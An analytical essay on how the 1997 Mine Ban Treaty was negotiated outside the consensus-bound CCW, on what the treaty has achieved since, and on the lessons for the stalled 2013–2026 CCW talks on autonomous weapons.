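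Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat, had been working on a draft treaty since the spring, which made the plan less reckless than it looked. Austria circulated a version to governments within weeks. It drew on the CCW talks and the treaty banning chemical weapons. The table shows what followed, and most of the figures come from Maslen and Herby.

| Date | Step | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Ottawa strategy conference | 50 participants, 24 observers |
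| December 1996 | UN General Assembly resolution urging a ban treaty | 157 in favour, 0 against, 10 abstentions |
| February 1997 | Vienna meeting on the text | 111 attended |
| April 1997 | Bonn meeting on verification | 121 attended |
| June 1997 | Brussels conference | 156 attended, 97 signed its declaration |
| September 1997 | Oslo conference | Adopted the treaty |
| December 1997 | Signing in Ottawa | 121 signed at the conference; Kenya, the next day, made 122 |

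Support for Axworthy's plan was weaker than the vote of 157 to none suggests. The resolution urged governments to negotiate a ban "as soon as possible" but did not specify a forum. A government could vote for it and still argue that the talks belonged in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating body in Geneva, which also decides by consensus.

The United States announced in January 1997 that it would seek a ban through the Conference on Disarmament. Britain proposed terms for the talks, but the members could not agree on them. In August, an official the Conference had appointed to look for acceptable terms reported that there was little point in deciding before the Ottawa treaty was signed in December. The Conference's consensus rule thus helped the Ottawa Process by blocking its main rival. France and Britain had both joined the Ottawa Process by August, Britain three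 weeks after an election changed its government.

Participants at the Vienna meeting disagreed over whether to keep the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Austria had copied the word from Amended Protocol II into its first draft, then removed it from the second after the Red Cross and the Campaign pressed for the change. In Bonn, governments disagreed over verification. Some wanted detailed checks like those in arms-control treaties, while others thought a clear prohibition mattered more. The Red Cross wanted independent investigation of reported mine use but urged governments not to let the issue hold up the ban. It argued that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification.

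### What each change of procedure did

To vote in Oslo, governments had to formally support the Brussels declaration, which called for a comprehensive ban. Those that refused could attend as observers. Voting delegates had therefore already accepted the goal of a ban, at least on paper, and could spend their time drafting it.

In Brussels, 97 of the 156 states present, or 62 per cent, signed the declaration. If all 156 had voted on a ban and only the signatories had supported it, they would have fallen seven votes short of two-thirds. This is only a rough test, since some governments joined later and others might have abstained. But as in Geneva, a looser voting rule alone might not have been enough to pass a ban.

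In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide any issue on which states could not reach consensus. Blocking a decision would therefore take 33 of the 97 voters, whereas a single state could block one in the CCW. Norway took the rule from the negotiations that had updated the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and Maslen and Herby describe it as a return to the traditional way of making the laws of war. Rutherford, in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, finds an older precedent in the peace conference of 1899, which used majority voting to ban expanding "dum-dum" bullets and chemical gases within a few months. However, voting does not guarantee a strong text. The Hague conference of 1907 also voted, but it produced only weak rules despite public anger over drifting mines.

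The two-thirds rule also protected the Austrian draft. A government needed two-thirds of the votes to change the draft's substance, so a deadlock over an amendment left the ban as it was, whereas in Geneva a deadlock would have preserved the rules of 1980. This reversal may have mattered more than the exact size of the majority, because supporters of a ban no longer had to make concessions to each objector.

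Representatives of nearly 70 organisations had followed the CCW's review conference, and the Campaign had spoken at its close. The Campaign had a larger role in Oslo, where it was an official observer alongside the UN and the Red Cross. It could not vote, but it could propose wording. The treaty's provision on helping survivors return to social and economic life began as a Campaign proposal. A delegation that tried to weaken the text could also expect campaigners to tell the press in its home country.

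The deadline limited how long a government that wanted an exception could stall. The CCW talks took three years, while Casey-Maslen puts the whole negotiation of the Mine Ban Treaty at less than one. But the deadline could also have backfired, because a signing ceremony with only thirty countries would have suggested that a ban had little support.

### The American conditions

The United States joined the process two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, wrote to other foreign ministers with five conditions for signing:

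- an exception for mines in South Korea;
- a definition that allowed anti-personnel mines in mixed systems such as Gator;
- a delay, either by raising the number of ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force or by letting countries defer some duties for nine years;
- stronger verification;
- a right to withdraw if a country's most important national interests were under threat.

The first version of the delay would have kept the treaty out of force until 60 countries had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and three-quarters of the countries that had historically produced and used mines. This would have brought back the veto, because China or Russia could have blocked the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it.

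The second version resembled the nine-year delay in Amended Protocol II. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate had told the closing session in Geneva in May 1996 that a delay of that length seemed excessive, fifteen months before his government asked for one.

Delegates in Oslo discussed the Korean exception at length, inside and outside the hall, but refused both it and the exception for mixed systems. They considered a general transition period that any country could use, but dropped it when the United States did not think it was enough for it to sign early. The American delegation withdrew its proposals when it became clear that they lacked support, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, before its scheduled three weeks ended.

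Delegates could refuse the American demands more easily because the conference could adopt a treaty without the United States. In the CCW, they would have had to meet those demands or end up with no text. We cannot know whether a Korean exception alone would have satisfied Washington, which had presented it as one of five conditions. Other countries with tense borders would probably have asked for the same exception.

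### Longer deadlines and almost no exceptions

The negotiators were much more flexible about time. The first Austrian draft gave members one year to destroy their stockpiles, the second gave three, and the final treaty gives four. The limit for clearing mined land rose from five years to ten, and badly affected countries can ask for extensions of up to ten years at a time. Several delegations had pointed out that a poor country with many minefields might stay out for fear of breaking the treaty as soon as it joined.

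Nearly all requests for permanent exceptions failed. Britain wanted one for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind, where plastic mines were hard to detect. Another government wanted to be able to use mines "under exceptional circumstances". The only exception that survived allows members to keep a small number of mines for training deminers. Treating exceptions more strictly than longer deadlines makes sense, because a country with a longer deadline, unlike one with an exception, must still end up without mines.

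Australia proposed exempting any mine whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference rejected the proposal, partly because nobody believed such a mine existed or was under development. The treaty therefore has no exemption for such a mine, even if a manufacturer now claimed to have built one with better sensors and software.

The pursuit of speed and broad support left the treaty weaker than some participants wanted. Switzerland wanted to oblige members to prosecute any of their nationals who used mines or ordered their use, but the conference did not adopt this proposal. Colombia and the Campaign had hoped that the treaty would expressly bind every party to a conflict, including rebel groups, but it does not. The treaty provides for annual reports and fact-finding missions to clarify doubts about a member's compliance, which is less than the advocates of detailed verification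 had sought.

### Why the process succeeded

Scholars disagree about why so many governments gave up a weapon their armies had used for decades. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argues that campaigners taught states what their interests were. He chose mines as a hard case because research on how non-governmental groups create new norms had mostly dealt with subjects other than security. In his account, officials who had seen mines as ordinary equipment came to see them as unacceptably harmful.

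In *Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement*, Cottrell (2009) asks when governments replace one international institution with another. He argues that campaigners attacked the legitimacy of the CCW, meaning the belief that governments ought to obey it, and that this helped turn a debate about controlling mines into one about abolishing them and made a new treaty possible.

The closing statements of May 1996 partly fit this account. A speaker for the Campaign said the ban movement had overtaken the CCW, but many friendly governments had not gone that far. New Zealand, Malta and Mexico still hoped to make progress at a later CCW review conference, and Canada planned to work both inside and outside the forum. Campaigners seem to have lost faith in the CCW before most governments did, and those governments left only after Axworthy had offered them another place to negotiate.

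The CCW was still useful. Standfield notes in *Regulating new tools of warfare* that weaker agreements preceded all six of the weapons treaties she examines, and the Mine Ban Treaty took several of its definitions from Amended Protocol II. Campaigners could also point to the public failure of the CCW talks.

Sceptics argue that governments ban only weapons they hardly need. Canada, for example, had no hostile land border and destroyed its entire stock of 92,551 mines in 1997. Many of the countries that refused to join, including India, Pakistan and both Koreas, expected to fight on land or had a border to defend. The blinding laser ban also fits this view.

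Sceptics have a harder time explaining how quickly support grew. About 50 governments publicly supported a ban in October 1996, and 121 signed one fourteen months later. The military value of mines cannot have fallen nearly enough in that time to account for the increase. Low military need may explain which governments were willing to sign, but not why they signed in 1997.

Chance probably also helped. Diana, Princess of Wales, a prominent supporter of the ban, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and her death drew extensive press attention to the conference. Maslen and Herby also give much of the credit to the conference chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, for keeping the talks moving.

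Defence ministry papers from the 1990s would help to decide between these explanations. If officials already thought anti-personnel mines had little military value when the campaign reached them, the sceptics would be largely right. If the armed forces argued that they needed mines and ministers overruled them, Price's account would be stronger.

Australia looks like the second case. The Strategist (2017) reports that the Australian army defended the tactical value of mines and lost the argument. Hugh White, then a senior defence official, recalled that three things had swung the debate: the indiscriminate nature of mines, the experience of Australians clearing them in Cambodia, and Australian casualties in Vietnam from mines that the enemy had dug up and reused. The first two support Price's argument, but the third is a military disadvantage, which a sceptic would expect to matter. The account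 also relies on one man's memory after twenty years, and Australia has no land border to mine.

Researchers could also compare countries that relied on mines to a similar extent but had campaigns of different strength. If Price is right, those with strong campaigns should have joined the treaty earlier. A sceptic would expect little difference, and would expect members to leave when they felt threatened, as five European countries have since done. To test Cottrell's explanation, researchers could read the papers that ban-supporting governments wrote between May and October 1996, which might show whether officials had come to see the CCW as illegitimate or merely as slow.

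Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, looks at a wider range of campaigns, including antinuclear ones, and identifies policy uncertainty, the chance to reframe an issue, ample resources and strategic partnerships as key to success. The mine campaign had all of these, but some failed campaigns might have had them too. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which has spent years in the CCW, is a partial test of whether these conditions are enough.

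Many governments were probably willing to consider a ban because they had little need for mines, and the campaign seems to have made it embarrassing for them to refuse. The new forum gave them a text to sign and a deadline for signing it. Without these, many might have gone on supporting a ban only in principle for years.

### The countries that stayed out

Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty at the signing ceremony. It needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, a compromise between governments that wanted more and those that thought 40 was too many. The fortieth came in 1998, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites Canada's Library of Parliament, which calls this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty.

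Because the treaty was negotiated outside the consensus forum, the United States, Russia and China could not veto it, but they also stayed out of it. Jody Williams, the Campaign's coordinator, took the treaty as proof that small and middle powers could work with civil society on humanitarian problems (*Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*). The small and middle powers had shown that they could write a strong treaty without the largest military powers, but its duties bind only the countries that choose to join.

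The Red Cross had accepted in advance that some countries would not join. At the Vienna meeting in February 1997, it told governments that no major humanitarian treaty had won universal membership at the start. It said that two of the great powers of 1899 had voted against banning dum-dum bullets, yet the vast majority of states had since observed the ban. It hoped a clear rule would also influence countries outside the treaty. A consensus text such as Amended Protocol II offered a more certain but much smaller gain, since it binds the United States and China but lets them keep anti-personnel mines.

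Maslen and Herby suggested that the CCW might need to review its practice of adopting agreements by consensus, and noted that its next review conference was due in 2001. CCW members still decide by consensus.

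## Autonomous weapons talks in the consensus forum, 2013 to 2026

The CCW's consensus rule, which kept a mine ban out of the convention in 1996, still applied when members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. By 2026 they had a set of principles, a list of elements for a possible agreement and a plan to draft a text by 2028, but they had not agreed that it should be binding.

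### From expert meetings to a list of elements

Diplomats met informally on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. CCW members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017 and also decides by consensus. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding, and members could not agree to start negotiations at a review conference in 2021.

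In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without settling whether it would be binding. The group agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the group's report as heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of the closed talks.

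Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, but these do not bind governments. The full Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Computer Weekly reports that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in the earlier committee vote, and that China, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining.

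Support has stayed high since. The committee vote in 2024 was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In 2025 it was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, 163 countries voted in favour.

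These votes overstate support for a treaty, much as the vote of 157 to none on mines did in December 1996. Governments could endorse the 2025 resolution without promising to negotiate, because it asked the CCW to finish its list of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States neither voted against the 2023 resolution in committee nor abstained, yet it opposed a binding treaty in 2026.

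### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Two proposals for negotiations were made before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). As chair, Schialer was seeking a compromise, so his proposal is a poor guide to Peru's own preference.

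The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal session. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026) that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

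A clear majority still wanted negotiations. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states on its side (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though the legal news service Jurist describes them more loosely as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. If all 98 are members of the CCW and would have voted for negotiations, they made up 77 per cent of its 128 members and had well over the 86 votes that a two-thirds rule would have required. Supporters of a mine ban did not have that many votes in 1996, so the consensus rule explains more of the failure this time.

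Among the governments that objected, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must also protect states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Most European governments were on the other side, though they did not all want the same thing. Three members of the European Union had co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol in 2027. For years, France, Germany and several others had promoted a "two-tier approach", which would outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. Switzerland, which is outside the Union, held the presidency and needed a text that nobody would block.

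The table follows the wording of the mandate as Løvold reports it.

| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
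| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Under the final text, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

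Losing the word "protocol" probably matters more than losing "negotiate". In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's experts do not know what legal form their text will take, so a government that dislikes the draft can spend two years arguing about its legal status.

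Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group may now draft an instrument, not merely a list of elements for one. The Red Cross, whose full statement is in ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In August it had published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain, and its president and the UN secretary-general had renewed a joint appeal for new rules. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that their first appeal, in 2023, had set 2026 as the deadline.

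### The proposed rules and what they borrow from mines

Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with restrictions on the kinds of target, how long and over how large an area the weapon operates, where armies may use it, and how humans supervise it and switch it off.

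The ban on targeting people draws the same line as the Mine Ban Treaty, between people and vehicles, and would have similar trouble with borderline cases. A weapon built to attack trucks also kills their drivers, and one that homes in on engine heat may hit a bus. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a prohibition on weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The words "or in practice" would close the gap that "primarily designed" left open in Amended Protocol II, because a maker could no longer rely on the weapon's intended purpose. They would also make the law harder to apply before a weapon is used, because nobody would yet know what it does in practice.

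The restrictions on time and area resemble the timers, fences and markings of Amended Protocol II. The newer proposal has one advantage, because a commander can recall a drone after an hour and inspect it, so a time limit need not depend on a mechanism that has been in the sand for two weeks.

The rule on understanding has no close counterpart in mine law, and its strictness depends on what "effects" means. If "effects" includes the identity of the victims, even a machine as predictable as a pressure mine could be illegal if it stays deployed long enough. If the word covers only the machine's response to a given input, the rule would mainly apply to software that its engineers cannot explain.

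### Target profiles

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons, has tried to describe all these systems in one vocabulary. In *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes, who had helped lead the campaign against cluster munitions, starts with weapons that apply force when their sensors detect a certain pattern. He calls that pattern of sensor readings the target profile. For a pressure mine, it is a load above a certain weight. For a drone that hunts radar transmitters, it is a radio signal of a certain type, and for a camera-guided drone, it may be any image that the software classifies as a tank.

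The profile is always a proxy for the thing the army wants to hit. The army may want to hit a tank, but the sensor records a mass of metal or a shape, and a tractor may produce the same reading. A lawyer can therefore ask what else fits the profile where the army will use the weapon. That question applies to both a mine and a drone running a neural network, and lawyers can answer it without deciding whether either is truly autonomous.

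Limits on area and time also matter because a drone that searches a larger area for longer will meet more civilian vehicles that match its profile. If these vehicles appear at a steady rate of r per square kilometre per hour, a drone searching an area A for a time T will meet r × A × T of them on average. At an invented rate of 0.02, a drone that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour meets an average of 0.2, or one for every five missions. With the same sensor and software, a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for a day meets 48. A steady rate understates the number for long deployments, because more civilians return to an area once the fighting stops. A short time limit reduces both the number of matches and the chance that the estimate is out of date.

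Machine learning makes a profile much harder to state. An engineer can write down the weight that sets off a mine, but nobody can list every image that a neural network would classify as a tank. A tester can only try a sample and estimate the rest, and two governments could disagree about the sample, as the Pentagon and its auditors disagreed about Gator duds. Article 36 supports a ban on profiles that represent people, which looks simpler, but a manufacturer could add people to a drone's list of targets with a software update, and an inspector would have even less to look at than the switch on the Spider mine system.

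The breadth of the concept is also a political problem. Many governments own anti-vehicle mines and ship-defence guns that are triggered when something matches a target profile, and they will want to know whether a new treaty covers these weapons. Exempting old equipment by name would be easy, but it would invite the competition for exceptions that the Oslo negotiators avoided in 1997.

### Why autonomous weapons are a harder subject for a campaign

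Rosert and Sauer (2021), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They argued that the newer campaign's strategy was unlikely to work because campaigners had modelled it on past successes without adapting it to autonomous weapons. They recommended changing the forum, the substance of the argument and the design of the rule. Four differences between the cases, described below, most strongly support their argument.

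| | Anti-personnel mines, 1996 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the object | A device that a person sets off | A laser designed to blind | Disputed; one drone may fly with or without a pilot |
| Visible victims | Thousands, many of them campaigning | None, but the injury is easy to picture | Few that anyone can trace to software |
| Value to armies | Modest, and some generals doubted it | Low | High and rising |
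| Harm so far | Decades of it | None | Some, on a limited scale |

Governments banned blinding lasers without waiting for victims, so the lack of a visible disaster cannot by itself explain why autonomous weapons remain legal. Military value fits the three cases better. Autonomous guidance lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy has jammed the pilot's radio link, an ability that armies in Ukraine badly want. Deen quotes Pete Hegseth as calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Hegseth meant drones in general, most of which people still pilot, but a government that holds this view will be reluctant to give up autonomous ones.

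Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify than mine victims were in the 1990s. Someone who loses a leg to a mine knows what caused the injury, but a family hit by a drone cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose them, since the wreckage may look the same and only the attacker may hold the records that would settle it. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts but not yet widely (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). If wider use follows, casualties could rise for years before investigators can attribute many of them to software. Even governments opposed to a ban might find it hard to refuse a duty to keep such records, so campaigners would do well to press for one.

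The vagueness about what would be regulated affects the argument for regulation as well as the law. In a 2019 article, Rosert and Sauer urged campaigners to put human dignity first, because better software might weaken claims that the weapons fail to tell soldiers from civilians. This was good advice, and the technology has improved a great deal since. But the dignity argument is harder to explain to the public. Anyone can understand that a mine may kill a child, but the claim that a machine wrongs a soldier by selecting him, even when the attack would be lawful, needs explaining, and some people will reply that being killed by an artillery shell is no more dignified. According to *Jurist*, Stop Killer Robots complained that the November decision delays prohibitions on "autonomous anti-personnel systems". The phrase links these weapons to the stigma of mines and describes them more exactly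 than "killer robots" does.

In other respects the campaign has the advantages the mine campaign had. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, Pope Leo XIV and most governments support it. Its lack of success despite this support suggests that partners, resources and a good frame are not enough. The evidence is weak, though, because the campaign has done most of its work in a forum where one government can block all the others.

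### The case for leaving

A vote in another forum could overcome the objection of a government that blocks consensus. Edwards cites the campaign's figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, about two-thirds of UN members, with roughly a dozen opposed. About 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW. Human Rights Watch favours the General Assembly partly because any UN member can take part there. The Assembly held its first autonomous weapons talks open to all states in New York in 2025.

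The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Days later the treaty's supporters put the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly also convened the conference that negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

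Willing governments could instead negotiate on their own, as they did over mines. They did so again after a CCW review conference failed to agree on cluster munitions in November 2006. Norway invited interested states to Oslo three months later, and they adopted a convention in May 2008. Rauf asks whether a similar "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons will follow. He thinks it depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the will to move. Løvold concludes that serious states must now negotiate elsewhere.

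Quick agreement matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines. Armies had owned mines for generations when the Ottawa Process began, so more people died with each year of talks, but what armies would have to give up hardly changed. With autonomous weapons, each year of purchases and training gives more governments something to lose from a ban. Türk has warned that the weapons could soon become widely accessible, and a country can accept a ban more easily before it has built its defence around them.

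### The case for staying

The main developers of autonomous weapons are in the CCW, and a treaty without them would govern mostly countries that have few such weapons. Many governments that signed the mine ban had stockpiles to destroy, so it could eliminate existing mines even without Russia or the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would mainly stop its members from buying them later. That would be useful if the technology spreads as Türk expects, but it would not directly restrain the armies closest to large-scale use.

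A consensus text could cover those armies, as Amended Protocol II does, though its rules would probably be modest. It might limit how long an autonomous weapon can search for targets and require that a commander be able to switch it off. One diplomat who attended the November talks said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". But two years of work could yield only a restatement of existing law, which Russia could then cite as proof that nothing more is needed.

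Leaving now would also be more awkward than leaving in 1996, when the CCW had finished its work on mines. The expert group on autonomous weapons will be meeting until 2028, so a hesitant government can decline an invitation to a separate process by saying that talks are already under way. Many of the 98 might do so.

It is also unclear what the 98 agree on. The seven-state proposal named no specific prohibitions, and a country can support a binding instrument while hoping for a weak one. The Brussels declaration of 1997 was a stricter test of support because it committed its signatories to a comprehensive ban. Rauf adds, as his personal view, that many delegations now regard the European Union as disruptive and hypocritical for its strong words on Ukraine and its relative silence on Gaza. If he is right, a process led by Brazil or Mexico would attract more countries than one led from a European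 capital.

### What the mine precedent supports

The history of landmine regulation gives governments that want a strong rule more reason to leave the CCW, and those that want some limit on the largest armies more reason to stay. Governments can also pursue both, as they did in 1996, when the same governments adopted the weak Amended Protocol II in May and met in Ottawa in October. A CCW draft could also supply definitions for a later treaty, as that protocol did.

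The move to Ottawa, however, worked because of preparation as much as frustration. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a list of elements for it and a large majority, but unlike the mine ban's supporters in late 1996, they do not yet appear to have a host or a deadline. They could start arranging both without leaving the Geneva talks. A short declaration naming the two prohibitions the Red Cross wants would show within months how many of the 98 states would sign.

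The end of the 2027 sessions would be a sensible time to decide. If the CCW draft contains no prohibition by then, a second year under the same veto is unlikely to add one and would give the armies in question more time to buy the weapons.

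## What the ban achieved and why some states have left it

The Mine Ban Treaty's results depend mostly on what its members do. They have destroyed tens of millions of anti-personnel mines and cleared a great deal of land. But five European members left between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine has claimed to suspend its obligations until its war with Russia ends.

### What members have to do

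The ban applies as soon as a country becomes a member. The country has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land. It can ask the other members for more time to clear land, but the treaty allows no extension for stockpiles. It must report its progress to the UN secretary-general by 30 April each year. Members that can afford to must also support the care of survivors.

The duty to clear covers all mined land under a country's "jurisdiction or control", whoever laid the mines. Ukraine therefore has to clear Russian mines from the land it holds, while Russia, as a non-member, owes nothing under the treaty. This is hard on a country that has suffered an invasion, but it gives the job to the government that can send deminers to the field. The army that laid the mines may have disbanded, or may still be shooting. If the duty fell on that army, somebody would also have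 to prove who laid each minefield before work began. (Abandoned AI agents pose a similar choice, because the company that hosts one may be easier to find than its owner.)

Affected members have a right to seek help with the cost. In 2024 donors gave $761 million for clearance and related work, and 26 affected countries spent another $306 million of their own, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The United States was one of the three largest donors, although it has not joined the treaty. Ukraine received a third of the donors' money, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or none. Only 5 per cent went specifically to helping victims.

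The treaty has no permanent inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation through the UN secretary-general, as Thailand did in July 2025 after mines injured several of its soldiers near the Cambodian border. Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying the mines recently, and Cambodia replied that they were old and lay on the Cambodian side. A British-based expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from pictures that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The Campaign's 2026 report still attributes new mine use in the area only to "unconfirmed actors", ABC News reports, so the request does not seem to have settled who was responsible.

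### Destroyed stockpiles and cleared land

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, cited by Global Rift, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. This result is the easiest to credit to the treaty, because members had a fixed deadline and the mines could be counted. Members would have scrapped some of these mines anyway, since Russia, China and other non-members also scrap obsolete mines, but the treaty barred members from replacing them.

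Two members have missed the deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Greece was due to finish in 2008 but still reported 261,347 mines in its latest annual return. Ukraine was due to finish in 2010 but has destroyed only slightly more than half of its original stock and reports about 3.4 million mines left. It promises to destroy them once the war is over and it has recovered its territory.

Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of. The latest is Croatia, which finished in March 2026, about thirty years after its war of independence. According to Global Rift, 99 countries had mined land in 1999 and 57 did in 2024. MAG's newer figure is at least 65 countries and other areas, but it includes places where contamination is only suspected, so the problem has not necessarily spread.

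According to MAG's summary of *Clearing the Mines 2026*, deminers worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. That is roughly one mine for every 1,400 square metres. Treaty members accounted for 95 per cent of the cleared land, and three of them, Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, for 81 per cent. Now that Croatia has finished clearing its mines, the worldwide total may well fall unless other countries speed up.

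Most of the land returned to people was never searched by deminers. In 2024 members declared 1,115 square kilometres safe, 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey, in which staff interview residents, check records and conclude that there is no good reason to suspect mines. This work is useful because a farmer gains as much from a field that was never mined as from one that has been cleared. However, the area of land "released" is a poor measure of how many mines have been removed.

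The ten-year limit for clearing land has worked less well than the limit for destroying stockpiles. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing all clearance by 2025. Landmine Monitor found that only five had finished since then, and that 26 of the 32 countries with a current deadline had been clearing land for 20 years or more. Fourteen asked for extensions in 2025. The negotiators allowed extensions with poor, heavily mined countries in mind, and most of those countries joined. The drawback is that countries that miss a deadline usually apply for more time.

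### How much of the casualty trend the treaty explains

Researchers recorded 165,724 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war from 1999 to 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year. Earlier editions of *Landmine Monitor* recorded about 9,000 in 1999, fewer than half that in 2013 and about 9,000 again in 2016. The annual total then fell to 4,709 in 2022 but was above the long-run average in 2025.

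The treaty covers only some of the weapons in these figures, which the Campaign breaks down by type for 2024.

| Weapon | Casualties in 2024 | Does the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | In most cases |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | Yes |
| Unexploded or abandoned shells, bombs and bomblets | 1,489 | No |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | Depends on the mine |
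| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | No |
| Unidentified devices | 255 | Unknown |

The top two rows account for 58 per cent of the casualties. Armed groups make most improvised mines, and the treaty applies to those groups only through the laws of the country they operate in. More than 50 member states have not passed adequate laws.

Slightly more than half of the casualties in 2024 were in countries outside the treaty. Between 2022 and 2024 the worldwide total rose by 1,570, while Myanmar's total rose by 1,484. In 2025 the worldwide total rose by another 650, and an increase of 587 in Syria would account for most of that. Neither country has ever joined the treaty. The recent rise is therefore poor evidence that the ban has failed among its members, although it shows how little the ban protects people elsewhere.

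The fall in casualties before 2013 is also weak evidence that the ban worked. Long wars in Angola and Sri Lanka, where both sides had used mines, ended in those years, so fewer people there would have stepped on mines even without a treaty. Researchers also miss many casualties, especially during wars, so changes in recording may explain part of any rise or fall.

The figures for factory-made anti-personnel mines are more informative, because the treaty was best able to remove these mines. In 2020 they caused 439 recorded casualties, about 6 per cent of the total. Even if many of the unspecified mines were also factory-made, that is a small share for a weapon that most armies had stocked a generation earlier. By 2024 the number had more than tripled, largely because of the wars in Myanmar and Ukraine. The treaty probably helped to make these mines rare, but nobody can say by how much without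 knowing how many its members would otherwise have laid. A researcher could better estimate the treaty's effect by pairing members with similar non-members and comparing their casualties in the ten years after a war.

### Did the ban influence countries that never joined?

Supporters of the treaty often argue that it made anti-personnel mines shameful even for governments that refused to sign. The strongest evidence for this comes from trade. Nine non-members, including China, India, Russia and the United States, have at some point formally halted exports. The Campaign began its research in 1999 and did not conclusively document any transfer of these mines between states until the United States shipped some to Ukraine in 2024.

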